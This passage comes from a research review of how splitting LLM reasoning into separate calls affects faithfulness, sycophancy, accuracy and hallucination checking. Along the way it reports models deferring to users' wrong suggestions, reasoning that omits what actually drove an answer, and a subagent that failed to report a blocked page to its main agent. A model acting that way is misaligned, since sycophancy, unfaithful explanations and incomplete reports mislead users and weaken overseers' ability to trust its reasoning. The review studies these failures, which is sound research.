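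The researchers then gave each model the verdict of a fresh copy of itself that had read both accounts with neutral labels. This reduced the bias much more than any instruction did. The copy received the whole dispute except which party was the user, so removing the biasing text protects a model even when nobody splits the question. The protection was again incomplete, since GPT-4.1 adopted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when that verdict favored the user and 76% when it didn't.

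Separate calls do have an advantage in such cases because they leave a record of the conflict. If the subanswers support one option but the model picks the user's suggestion in the final call, a reader can see that something other than the subanswers determined the choice.

### Subquestions that nobody could answer

Isolating the calls kept out the user's suggestion, but sometimes also kept out information needed to answer a subquestion. Radhakrishnan and colleagues observed that the decomposing model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without more context. It might then repeat the subquestion in the next round without adding the missing context, and again get no answer. They don't report how often this happened, so its contribution to the 3.8-point gap is unknown.

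The repetition suggests that an answer of "Unknown" did little to help the model find the fault. Christian and Mazor noticed something similar when they let the models write their own prompts to a fresh copy. In some decisions about matters such as loans and promotions, the model sent the case details but left out the question, as if the copy could read the earlier conversation. In the disputes, the models rarely used the copy, and when they did, they often gave it too little information.

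Context loss can even look like protection against bias. In a further test, users described themselves and their views before asking about philosophy, politics or language technology. An unbiased model would disagree with the user in about half of its answers. The model disagreed in 14.7% under factored decomposition, 4.7% under chain of thought and 5.2% under chain-of-thought decomposition. Radhakrishnan and colleagues don't count the higher rate under factored decomposition as a success for separate calls. They think the model was still trying to work out what the user believed and failed because it phrased its subquestions badly, which would mean that context loss caused the improvement.

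They also found that the model openly discussed the user's views in these cases. The bias was visible in its reasoning, so even a real reduction in bias would be weak evidence about faithfulness.

The decomposing model can also fail in the opposite way, by copying too much into a subquestion. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, object that each subproblem in factored decomposition can still depend on something the explanation never mentions. They cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job. The model preferred the woman, even after the experimenters swapped the applicants' genders, but its explanations never gave gender as a reason. If a subquestion quotes an applicant's description in full, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues recommend in their decomposition prompt, it includes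 the applicant's gender, which can still influence the answer even though the subquestion is answered in a separate call.

Sometimes the subanswers were clear but supported more than one option. One question was when to watch out for vampires, and the first option was that vampires aren't real. The subanswers were that vampires don't exist, that they are active at night, and that one should watch out for them during a new moon. No option mentioned a new moon, and in the final call the model chose "in dark places". With chain-of-thought decomposition, the model also stated that vampires are fictional but then chose "at night". Both methods made much the same mistake, so answering subquestions in isolation can't fully explain it.

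### How well the tests measure faithfulness

The vampire example also shows a gap in the tests. Removing or altering a subanswer may well have changed the final answer, and the reasoning would then have counted as faithful, even though a reader couldn't tell from the subanswers why the model chose dark places over night-time. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, uses a stricter definition that would catch this kind of problem. Altering the reasoning must change the model's position, and each part of the output must either agree with what came before or explain why it departs from it.

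Tests that plant a hint have the opposite weakness, because they may class reasoning as unfaithful when it did affect the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots in cases that a hint test had classed as unfaithful. If the answer changes, the reasoning had some influence, even though it left out the hint. Similarly, the user's remark in the 2023 experiment may have affected the answers through the written steps, in which case the steps were incomplete but still influenced the answers.

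Measures of this kind may also fail when the model's answer is wrong, which is when they are most needed. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) audited several, including one similar to the truncation test that removes a single step at a time, and concluded that they do not detect unfaithful reasoning in those cases.

These criticisms don't overturn the 2023 ranking. Factored decomposition came first in tests with rather different weaknesses, so a flaw in one test would not explain its results in the others. The size of its advantage is harder to establish, because there is no common unit for measuring how much more faithful the reasoning became.

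### Evidence from newer models

Claude 1.3 is several generations old, and no published study appears to have repeated the full comparison on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. Nobody therefore knows whether factored decomposition still produces more faithful reasoning in these models, or how much it reduces their accuracy.

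The problem it was meant to solve persists. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured how often the answers of 16 models depended on the individual steps they had written. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary. For Claude Opus, the figure was at most 15% on each of six tasks, with accuracy between 86% and 96%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 54% of steps were necessary on school arithmetic, where it was right 92% of the time. Accurate models therefore often, but not always, write mostly unnecessary steps, so a new comparison would have to include several models.

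Chain of thought may also affect sycophancy differently now. In the 2023 experiment, a wrong suggestion lowered the model's accuracy more with chain of thought than with few-shot examples alone. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) finds that chain of thought reduces sycophancy but also masks it. If reasoning in a single context already reduces sycophancy, separate calls would improve accuracy less, though readers would still want to know when the user's opinion decided the answer.

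Luo and colleagues' work is the closest to a follow-up on current models. They treat factored decomposition as one of the existing methods to improve on, and propose removing suspect text from the question instead of splitting it. The model first answers the question and explains its answer. A second model then deletes the parts of the question that the explanation didn't rely on, and the first model answers the shortened question in a fresh context.

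They tested this on questions where a planted hint had changed the model's answer. For each part of the prompt, they compared how strongly it influenced the answer with how often the explanations cited it. The correlation between the two rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion raised it only to 0.48 and 0.57. Removing the text worked better than asking the model to disregard it, as in the disputes that Christian and Mazor studied.

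This method can also lose context. If the explanation omits a fact that the model properly used, the second model deletes that fact from the question, and the new answer can't draw on it. But the rest of the question remains, and the final call never contains the deleted hint, unlike the recomposition call in factored decomposition.

Training may make reasoning more faithful without withholding context from the model. Radhakrishnan and colleagues expected that it could improve the trade-off they had found between faithfulness and accuracy, and *LIFT* (2025) gives some support for this. The study trained three models to make their answers depend more on their reasoning. Scores on a truncation test rose for every model on every benchmark, with no significant change in accuracy. More faithful reasoning therefore does not have to reduce accuracy, and the loss in 2023 may have come from the particular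 method used.

### Two changes at once

The experiment also doesn't show how much of the drop in accuracy is due to context loss. Bu and colleagues point out that going from chain-of-thought decomposition to factored decomposition changes both the number of calls and the information available in each call. The experiment didn't include a version with separate calls that each contained the original question.

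Such a version would have helped to explain both main results. If its accuracy had come close to the 85.6% of chain-of-thought decomposition, missing context would be the likely cause of the loss. If it had stayed near 81.8%, the cause would lie elsewhere, perhaps in the handovers between calls or in the instruction to defer to the subanswers. Such a version would also have put the user's suggestion back into every call, so faithfulness should have fallen if isolation had improved it, and stayed high if the format and instructions had. In 2026, Bu and colleagues ran the accuracy half of this comparison, keeping the number of calls fixed and changing only whether the original problem was visible.

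## The 2026 experiment on hiding the original problem from later calls

Most of the models that Bu and colleagues tested solved fewer problems when the later calls did not include the original problem. The size of the drop depended heavily on the information passed from one call to the next.

### Two versions of the same pipeline

A pipeline here is a fixed sequence of calls. The first call reads the problem and writes a message, the second reads that message and writes another, and the last gives the answer in a set format. The experiment's main pipeline has four calls. The first lists the quantities and the question, the second writes the arithmetic expressions to compute, and the other two turn these into an answer.

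In the strict version, each call after the first contains only the message from the call before it, and its prompt tells the model that it doesn't have the original problem. In the full version, the program also copies the problem into every later call. The model, the instructions, the problems and the limit on the length of each reply are the same in both versions. Bu and colleagues call the difference in accuracy the decomposition tax:

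tax = accuracy(full) − accuracy(strict)

A tax of 10 points means that hiding the problem cost 10 correct answers in every 100. To locate the loss, they also ran versions in which only one of the later calls, call *i*, gets the problem back:

stage tax(*i*) = accuracy(only call *i* sees the problem again) − accuracy(strict)

The stage taxes need not add up to the total, because two different calls may each be able to restore the same missing fact.

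The experiment covers 21 open-weight models with 1 billion to 24 billion parameters. Each comparison uses 200 problems from either GSM-Hard, a harder rewrite of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, or MATH-500, a selection from the MATH benchmark. As a reference, every model also solved the problems in a single call with chain of thought.

### How much accuracy the models lost

The table gives the percentage of MATH-500 problems solved with the main pipeline. It lists the model with the largest loss, followed by the three newest models in the study.

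| Model | Strict | Full | Single call | Tax (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12B | 15.0 | 55.5 | 79.5 | 40.5 |
| gemma-4-12B | 45.0 | 82.0 | 86.5 | 37.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5 | 78.0 | 81.5 | 22.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 10.0 |

Gemma-4-12B does much better at math than its predecessor in a strict pipeline, but its performance still drops by nearly as much when the original problem is hidden from later calls.

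The main analysis has 118 tests across three pipelines and both benchmarks. With so many tests, some would look significant by chance. After the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, 70 remained significant. After the stricter Holm correction, which limits the chance of even one false positive, 54 did. The loss is therefore common but not universal. Of the 20 models tested on the main pipeline, 17 had a loss on MATH-500 whose 95% interval lay entirely above zero, and 16 had one on GSM-Hard.

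Even with the problem restored to every call, the main pipeline scored an average of 12 points lower than a single call and beat it in 17 of 104 comparisons. Where a single call beat the strict version by more than 5 points, restoring the problem closed a median of 63% of the gap. So about a third of what these models lost by working in stages had another cause. Some single-call replies hit the length limit, so the true gap may be larger.

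### Missing content or missing length

The full version gives the model more text, so Bu and colleagues tested whether extra text alone would help. They replaced all but at most one of the problem's words with blanks, keeping the layout and word count. This placebo added at least 60% as many tokens as the real problem did. It changed accuracy on GSM-Hard by −1.0, −0.5 and −1.0 points for the three models tested. The researchers did not run the placebo on MATH-500, where the largest losses occurred.

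Showing half of the problem's words recovered almost none of the loss either. Three quarters of the words recovered between 15% and 40%, and the rest came back only with the last quarter. Bu and colleagues had wrongly predicted that half the words would recover at least 30% on all three models. The result makes sense for arithmetic, where one missing word can make a problem unsolvable. For example, "Anna has 2 ___ than Elsa" is almost useless without the missing word. A developer who copies in only part of the problem to save tokens may recover little of the loss.

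Other checks make a technical fault unlikely. Qwen2.5-7B's tax on MATH-500 was 38.0 points when it always chose the most likely next word, and averaged 39.2 points over 20 runs with random sampling. On a different type of graphics card, the tax was 38.5 points. At the standard reply limit, the program could read at least 95.5% of the final MATH-500 answers in every version, so unreadable answers can't account for losses of this size.

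Bu and colleagues didn't give the strict version an equal amount of extra computation, which it could have used for a second attempt. They had also registered the study to test a different claim, and they wrote down how to group the significance tests only after the runs had finished. Neither point casts doubt on the largest results, but the exact count of 70 depends on choices like these. When they dropped repeat tests and strict runs with too many unreadable answers, 52 of 94 tests remained significant.

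### What the first call writes down

The average tax was 15.2 points in pipelines that began with a bare list of quantities and the question, and 3.9 points in a pipeline whose first call restated them in the model's own words.

A list and a restatement differ in format as well as content. To separate the two, Bu and colleagues built four versions of a three-call pipeline. The first call wrote either a list or prose, and its instruction either did or didn't ask for "every relationship stated between them" in addition to the quantities and the question. These are the taxes for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, in points:

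| What the first call must keep | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

The bare list did far more damage than the separate effects of the two changes would suggest. Prose probably preserves some relationships even without an instruction, because it is hard to write a sentence about two quantities without mentioning how they are connected. A list lets the model put one number under the other without stating the connection.

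Gemma-3-12B is an extreme case. Across nine models, asking for the relationships lowered the tax by an average of 6.3 points, and writing prose lowered it by 5.2. When the first call wrote a list, asking for the relationships helped all nine models on MATH-500 and three of four on GSM-Hard. But a fuller message did not always prevent a large loss, as Qwen3-4B lost 34.0 points on MATH-500 in the pipeline that began with a restatement.

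Part of the accuracy loss came from an instruction whose wording, "the numerical quantities given," suits a word problem about apples better than a question about polynomials. When Bu and colleagues removed the mathematical vocabulary from the three-call pipeline, the loss from using the bare list on MATH-500 fell by 11.5 to 35.0 points on each of the seven models that had one. The same kind of rewording didn't help gemma-3-12B in a four-call pipeline, where its loss rose from 35.5 to 45.0 points.

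Asking for relationships won't catch every omission. *Focused Chain-of-Thought* (2025) describes a method where a model extracts a problem's facts into a structured list and then reasons from the list. In rare cases, the extraction left out an instruction to give the answer as a percentage, which is neither a quantity nor a relationship, and the model answered 0.05 instead of 5%. The smallest model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, extracted facts so poorly that a larger model had to extract them instead.

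A message can also keep a fact but no longer show why it matters. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studies handovers between AI agents in which the first agent has correctly found a safety reason not to proceed. The text the next agent receives may still mention the subject but no longer make clear that it rules out an action. The 2 in the bad note about Anna's apples has a similar fault.

### Whether the next call may reason afresh

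Bu and colleagues also compared two instructions for the receiving call. One required the model to output only the expressions to compute, and the other let it reason step by step first. In a four-call pipeline, the expressions-only instruction raised the tax for 10 of 11 models on each benchmark.

For the older models on MATH-500, hiding the original problem mattered less than the content and format of the message (7.0 points against 12.4, on average). For gemma-4-12B, hiding the problem mattered more, at about 14 points against 1. Advice about writing better notes may therefore help some newer models less, although asking for relationships in a list still helped all three of the newest models.

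Bu and colleagues tested a rule that a call with room to reason can do without the original problem. They sealed seven predictions before running two new pipelines, one of which contained two bare lists written to the same specification. One list went to a call that could only output expressions, and the other went to a call that could reason. Under the rule, only the first call should have gained from seeing the problem again.

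On all four models, the call that could reason gained more. The stage tax for gemma-3-12B was 9.0 points at the restricted call and 46.0 at the reasoning call; for Qwen2.5-7B it was 8.0 and 27.0. Of the four predictions that could distinguish the rule from a simpler alternative, three failed and the fourth was void. Bu and colleagues now suspect that the loss is greatest at the call that does the most substantial reasoning. But in this pipeline that call was also allowed to reason, so they can't tell which property matters.

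Step-by-step reasoning failed to make up for a poor note because it can only recover facts that the note implies. No rule predicted where the loss would occur, so a developer has to restore the original problem to one call at a time and measure the result.

### Which call should see the problem again

If a developer shows the problem to only one later call, choosing one further down the pipeline can improve accuracy more than choosing the earliest, even though everything afterwards depends on the earliest. Bu and colleagues tested this in a pipeline where the first call wrote a full restatement and the second wrote a bare list. For gemma-3-12B, showing the problem to the call that wrote the list lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Showing it to the call that read the list raised accuracy by 23.5 points, nearly all of the 25.0 gained by showing it to every later call.

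Showing the original problem to the call after the list worked better than showing it to the call before the list on all seven models and both benchmarks. On MATH-500, showing it to the call before the list was slightly worse than doing nothing on every model. The experiment doesn't explain the harm, but the lack of benefit makes sense, because the call that writes the list already has a good restatement, and anything else the model learns from the original must still fit into the same list. When the bare list came first, both later calls came after the context was lost, and restoring the problem to either one helped about equally.

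### Why the loss is ten times the one found in 2023

In the Anthropic experiment, separate calls lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. The most important difference from the strict pipeline is that Radhakrishnan and colleagues hid the question only from the calls that answered subquestions, so the model could still use the question itself after a useless subanswer. In the strict pipeline, even the last call lacks the problem, so no later step can restore what the first message left out.

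Bu and colleagues tried their method on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but the condensed message dropped the answer options. The last call then had to name a letter without knowing what the letters stood for. The program could extract an answer in only 29.5% of cases, and Bu and colleagues excluded the results. The 2023 experiment also used multiple-choice questions, but its recomposition prompt listed the options again.

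Many of the 2023 subquestions were about general knowledge, which a model can supply from its training, but training can't supply the numbers in a particular mathematics problem. The 2023 model also had all the subanswers when it wrote its final answer, whereas a strict call has only the most recent message.

The two figures are also hard to compare directly because the 40.5 is the largest of many results, while the 3.8 from 2023 is an average over four benchmarks for one model. It is fairer to compare the 3.8 with the 2026 averages, which are 15.2 points for bare lists and 3.9 for restatements. The 3.9 is close to the 2023 figure, but this is probably a coincidence because the tasks are so different. The 2023 figure also compares separate calls with a single context, while the tax compares two sets of separate calls. Measured against a single call, gemma-3-12B lost 64.5 points.

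The 2026 experiment makes context loss a more likely explanation for the 2023 gap, but it doesn't show how much of the gap context loss caused. If restoring the question had closed 63% of that gap, it would have recovered about 2.4 points, but there is no evidence that the 63% figure applies to trivia and science questions. Bu and colleagues also didn't measure faithfulness, so their results don't show whether the reasoning remains as good a guide to the answer when every call includes the problem.

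### Limits of the experiment

Both main benchmarks are mathematical, so Bu and colleagues also used a last-letter task, with pipelines whose instructions don't mention numbers. Only two models gave usable results on both tasks. With a condensed list, the tax for Qwen2.5-7B was 27.0 points on MATH-500 and 7.5 on last letters, and for Qwen3-4B it was 17.0 and 0.5. With a fuller prose message, both models' taxes were again smaller on last letters. Two models are slim evidence, but the results fit the earlier ones on tasks that split cleanly, since a model can copy out a list of words with little loss.

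Another limit is that the strict version hides both the original problem and every message except the latest one from late calls. Restoring the problem may make up for some of the lost messages, so the tax can include the effect of losing those messages as well as the effect of losing the problem. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the two. The models were also small by current standards, and none of the studies of larger models below repeats the experiment exactly, though several vary how much history passes from one call or agent to the next.

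### Lost history in larger models

There is a general reason to expect a loss. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, write *Y* for the correct answer, *C* for the full context and *M* for a message that a model produces from *C*. A result called the data processing inequality then gives

I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The proof for accuracy is simple. Anyone with the full context could write the same message and then do whatever the reader of the message would have done. The best possible use of *C* is therefore at least as accurate as the best possible use of *M*.

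Real models don't make the best possible use of a context. Tran and Kiela compared a single call with a chain of separate calls to the same model, under the same limit on total reasoning tokens. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single call averaged 41.8% and the chain 37.9% across four models and two sets of multi-hop questions. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four, the difference was about one point. They then tested a smaller model with random parts of the input replaced by random tokens. The single call still did better with 30% replaced, but the chain did clearly better with 70% replaced.

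A summary can therefore help by sparing the next call a long or confusing text. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) defines the harm from a handover as the extra failures from starting with a summary, plus the failures that the longer text would have caused. The longer text should cause few failures when it is a mathematics problem of a few lines, but it may cause more when it is an agent's history of several hours.

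In *The Handoff Tax* (2026), Ganz, Nacson and colleagues had one coding agent start repairing a software fault and another finish. The second agent always received the edited files, but the amount of the first agent's history it received varied. When GPT-5.6 Sol took over from the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna, it solved 67.5% of tasks with the full history and 79.7% with none. When Luna took over from Sol, it solved 81.0% with the history and 75.4% without it. Two Claude models showed the same pattern. Earlier messages may therefore be worth dropping if a weaker model wrote them, but the original problem is not.

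*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, on small text games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In the other, a chain of eight agents played one round each, and each left its successor a note of at most 300 characters. In the later rounds, GPT-6 Astra averaged 4.57 out of 5 with its full memory, 4.12 in the chain, and 2.21 when it played a single round with no information. The chain therefore lost 19% of the model's gain from experience. The other five models lost 26% to 48%.

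Liu then looked at the games with the largest losses. A fresh agent with the complete record did as well as one that had played every round, so changing agents didn't cause the loss. The 300-character limit explained only part of it. When the writer of each note could read the full record instead of just the previous note and one round, notes of the same length recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

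Better instructions to the writer hardly helped, in contrast to what Bu and colleagues found. The first call in their pipeline has the whole problem, so an instruction to keep the relationships can work. An agent in Liu's chain often hasn't received enough information to state the rule, however it is instructed. Giving the writer the record resembles restoring the problem after a lossy handover, since the notes that reach each writer have already lost information along the way.

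The choice of what to keep also matters for large models. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) had models continue work that another model had begun, and counted the tasks on which the models met every requirement. GPT-5.4 did so on 44.7% of tasks when it received the most recent part of the transcript, 52.1% when it received an organized summary of the same length, and 57.9% when it received the complete history. All six models tested did best with the complete history.

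### Models that write their own subtasks

Many current systems resemble the 2023 design more than the strict pipeline. A main agent keeps the original request and sends subtasks to fresh copies of itself, called subagents. Li, Goswami and colleagues (2026) tested this design on competition mathematics in *Hermes*. Qwen3-4B solved 37.1% of the problems in a single context and only 16.2% when it could delegate, although delegation gave it up to seven times as much context in total. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 did at least as well with delegation as without it. Strong models can therefore split mathematics problems without losing accuracy when the main agent still has the problem and decides what to send. The results don't show how these models would do if the final call had only a note.

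Splitting a task can even help a small model a lot if the separated part needs no judgment. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (Gowda, 2026) tested this in 3D scene editing, using ordinary code for tasks such as finding which object a request referred to. A half-billion-parameter model's score rose from 27% to 85%, while the best Claude model's rose from 89% to 90%. The method assumes that the code gives the model all the information it needs. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) likewise finds that subagents tend to help when few steps in one part of a task depend on steps in another, and that a single agent often handles tightly connected work better.

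Delegation can also fail in web search, where there seem to be few such connections. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked models for lists of independent facts, such as the publication years of five books. Either a single agent did all the searching, or a main agent without search access sent each item to a subagent and got back only its final answer. For facts from before the models' training data ended, both methods averaged 77%. For later facts, the single agent averaged 75% and delegation averaged 66%. The largest drop was for GPT-5 on recent economic growth rates, from 89% to 35%.

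The items made sense in isolation, so the lack of the original problem can't explain this. Sometimes the main agent added a false detail to the request. For example, it mistook the novel *The Calamity Club* for a film and asked for its release year. Information also got lost in the subagents' replies. One subagent couldn't open a World Bank page because the site blocked automated visitors, but it didn't report this, and the main agent kept sending requests that ran into the same block. Stojanovska and colleagues then told the subagents to report such failures, which brought only limited gains.

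## Checking a draft claim by claim in separate calls

Separate calls can also check an answer that a model has already written. Two methods from 2023 divide a draft into small claims or questions and handle each one in a fresh context. Both worked better this way than when the model checked everything in one context. These calls mainly leave out the draft, which the model tends to repeat and usually doesn't need when checking a single fact.

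### Checking a summary against its source

In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) try to detect hallucinations in summaries. They call a claim hallucinated if the source document doesn't support it, even if the claim is true. Suppose a document describes how a city introduced a public transport policy, and a summary adds that the aim was to make the city more sustainable. That claim is a hallucination unless the document gives sustainability as the aim.

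One call extracts the claims from a summary. In a separate call for each claim, the model is given the claim and the source document and judges whether the document supports the claim. A program then combines the judgments into a score for the whole summary. The checking calls omit the rest of the summary, but each includes the full document and therefore all the evidence.

With GPT-4, a claim's score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether the document supports the claim. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, didn't provide these probabilities. George and Stuhlmüller instead had it reason step by step, quote the document, and answer yes or no, which they scored as 1 or 0.

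### Multiplying the probabilities

The probability that a summary contains no hallucination is, on their assumptions, the product of the probabilities for its claims:

*P*(summary) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

The product falls quickly as a summary gets longer. If each of ten claims has a 0.95 probability of being supported, the product is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. With twenty such claims it is about 0.36. The score also depends on how finely the model splits the text, a problem that *DecMetrics* (2025) points out in claim-based scores. If the model split the same ten-claim summary into only five claims, each at 0.95, the score would be about 0.77.

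George and Stuhlmüller assume for simplicity that the claims are right or wrong independently. In a real summary, several claims are often wrong for the same reason, for instance because the model misread one result and wrote three sentences about it. The probability that all ten claims are correct could range from 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.50, if no two errors ever occurred in the same summary, to 0.95, if the claims were always right or wrong together. The 0.60 that comes from assuming independence is near the low end of that range.

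The program compares the score with a threshold to reach a verdict. George and Stuhlmüller write that a summary counts as hallucinated if the product is greater than the threshold. This must be a slip for "less than", because a high product means that all the claims are probably supported.

Because ChatGPT answers yes or no, the product is 1 if every claim passes and 0 if any claim fails, so a summary scores 0 if even one supported claim is wrongly rejected. A checker that wrongly rejected 5% of supported claims, independently each time, would flag about 40% of fully accurate ten-claim summaries.

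Later methods combine the claims differently. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), which uses GPT-5.4 to check summaries, takes the mean of the claim scores. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, use the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product and doesn't fall just because a text is longer. Here is what each rule gives for three summaries with ten claims:

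| Claim scores | Product | Geometric mean | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

The mean is a reasonable measure of how much of a summary is reliable, but it scores a summary with one plainly false claim nearly as high as one with ten likely claims. Oukelmoun and colleagues want a single clear contradiction to flag the whole text. Their program compares each claim with the full source and with progressively smaller pieces of it, and records the strongest support and the strongest contradiction it finds. If, for any claim, the contradiction is at least as strong as the support, the text gets the worst possible score. With small models, this beat methods that use similarly little computation on three of four benchmarks. The method could also cause context loss, since a piece of the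 source may seem to contradict a claim only because the qualifying sentence is in the next piece.

### How much the separate calls added

George and Stuhlmüller tested their method on part of HaluEval, a benchmark that gives two summaries of each document, one of which contains a subtle hallucination. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 61.2 | 75.5 |
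| Claims listed and checked in one prompt | 63.3 | not reported |
| Claims checked in separate calls | 71.2 | 76.2 |

The middle row matters most because it separates the effect of listing the claims from the effect of isolating them. Listing and checking them in one prompt was hardly better than ordinary chain of thought. Moving the checks into separate calls added 7.9 points, over seven times the standard error if the one-prompt test used the same 4,000 items as the others. Some of this gain may have come from checking each claim more carefully rather than from hiding the other text, since a model that gets one claim per call can't skim a list.

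For GPT-4, the gain over chain of thought was 0.7 points, less than the standard error of about one point. The claim checks also answered "Yes" or "No" without written reasoning, so the two GPT-4 methods differ in more than the use of separate calls. Still, the pattern resembles the one for answering questions from memory, where written subquestions helped Qwen2.5-72B much more than GPT-5.1.

### Hallucinations in summaries of research papers

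George and Stuhlmüller then took 200 search queries from Elicit, the AI research assistant they worked on, and had models summarize what eight abstracts said about each one. To save computation, they treated each sentence as a claim, checked only sentences with citations, and showed each checking call only the cited abstracts. They then gave the model critiques of the sentences that failed the check and asked it to correct the summary.

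They inspected about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts by hand. They agreed every time GPT-4 had called a claim supported, but only 66% of the time when it had called one unsupported. They therefore took two thirds of the reported number as their best estimate of the true number of hallucinations per summary:

| Model that wrote the summary | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.62 | 0.49 |
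| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Claude 2 | 1.55 | 0.95 |
| Claude Instant | 1.57 | 1.24 |

The adjustment assumes that the false alarm rate is the same for every model and doesn't change after revision. The size of the improvement also depends on which model is the judge. When ChatGPT's summaries were corrected with ChatGPT's critiques, the unadjusted count fell from 0.97 to 0.66 with ChatGPT as judge, but rose from 0.89 to 0.98 with GPT-4 as judge. When the same summaries were corrected with GPT-4's critiques, the count fell from 0.89 to 0.45 with GPT-4 as judge, but only from 0.97 to 0.85 with ChatGPT as judge. A summary revised to address one model's critiques will naturally score better when that model is the judge, so the table probably overstates the improvement.

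People find these errors hard to judge too. In one example, a summary reported that a study had found that family doctors who held their own budgets got shorter waiting times for their patients, but the abstract stated only that the study investigated whether they did. George and Stuhlmüller think they would have missed many such errors without GPT-4's critiques. The non-expert contractors they gave the work to agreed with one another on only 38% of unsupported claims. The method can direct a person to a suspicious sentence, but that person may still need some expertise to judge whether the sentence is supported.

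### Chain-of-Verification

A model that has no source document must check its draft against what it learned in training. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had Llama 65B do this in four steps. The model drafts an answer, writes verification questions about the facts in it, answers them, and revises the draft. For example, a model asked for politicians born in New York may list Hillary Clinton. If it then answers "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" with "Chicago", it can drop her from the list when it revises.

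They compared four variants, which differ in what the model sees when it answers the verification questions and in how it uses the answers:

| Variant | What the model sees when it answers | Wikidata precision | Wiki-Category precision | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | – | 0.17 | 0.12 | 55.9 |
| Joint | The draft and all the questions | 0.29 | 0.15 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | All the questions, without the draft | 0.36 | 0.21 | – |
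| Factored | One question | 0.32 | 0.22 | 63.7 |
| Factor+revise | One question; further calls compare the answers with the draft | – | – | 71.4 |

In the Wikidata and Wiki-Category tests, the model lists people or things of a given kind, and precision is the share of listed items that are correct. FActScore is the percentage of facts in a biography that are supported by reference texts, as judged by a fact-checking model.

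The two-step variant hides the draft but keeps the questions together, so it shows the effect of hiding the draft alone. This raised precision by 0.06 or 0.07 on both list tests. Also giving each question its own call made precision slightly worse on one test and slightly better on the other, but each test has fewer than 60 questions, so neither of these small differences is strong evidence. Most of the benefit seems to come from hiding the draft.

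Checking improves these answers mainly by deleting facts. In the biographies, the average number of facts fell from 16.6 with no checking to 12.3 with factor+revise. Based on the scores, roughly 9.3 facts were correct before checking and 8.8 after, while the number of false facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5.

### Hiding a draft and hiding evidence

Dhuliawala and colleagues attribute the benefit of isolation to the fact that models tend to repeat false statements in their context, including ones they wrote themselves. A visible draft therefore acts somewhat like the user's wrong suggestion in the Anthropic experiment.

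The model often gives a better answer when it can't see the draft. On the Wikidata test, only about 17% of the names in the original lists were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly. The model therefore had information it could use to correct its lists, although the two figures measure different things, since recalling a Boston-born politician is harder than recalling where a particular politician was born. If a checker were right about 70% of the correct entries and 70% of the incorrect ones, deleting what it rejected would raise a list from 17% to about 32% correct. The factored variant reached 0.32, but the match is partly luck, because even a wrong answer about someone's birthplace usually names some other city and so still leads to the deletion of an incorrect entry.

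Checking a claim in a separate call can help if the call leaves out the draft but keeps the original problem. Suppose a draft claims that Elsa and Anna have 7 apples together. A model given the problem without the draft can work out that the total is 12, which exposes the mistake. If the model also sees the draft, it may repeat the 7. A model given only the question "How many apples do they have together?" can't catch the mistake because it lacks the numbers.

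Both 2023 methods leave the model with evidence for checking each claim. Factored Verification supplies the source document with every claim, and Chain-of-Verification asks about facts the model may have learned in training. The strict pipelines that Bu and colleagues tested, by contrast, withheld the evidence.

A verification question can also reintroduce part of the draft by stating the claim to be checked. When asked "Was Fumio Kishida born on July 27, 1957?", ChatGPT answered yes, but when asked when he was born, it gave the correct date, July 29. On the Wiki-Category test, the factored variant scored 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes-or-no questions. With the draft in view, both kinds of question scored 0.15. Factored Verification has to state the claim, but it also gives the model the source document to rely on.

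Some newer designs give the checker the full draft. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) sends each claim to a separate call together with the response it came from. The response helps clarify what the claim refers to, but other mistakes in it may influence the verdict.

### Why bringing the draft back worked best

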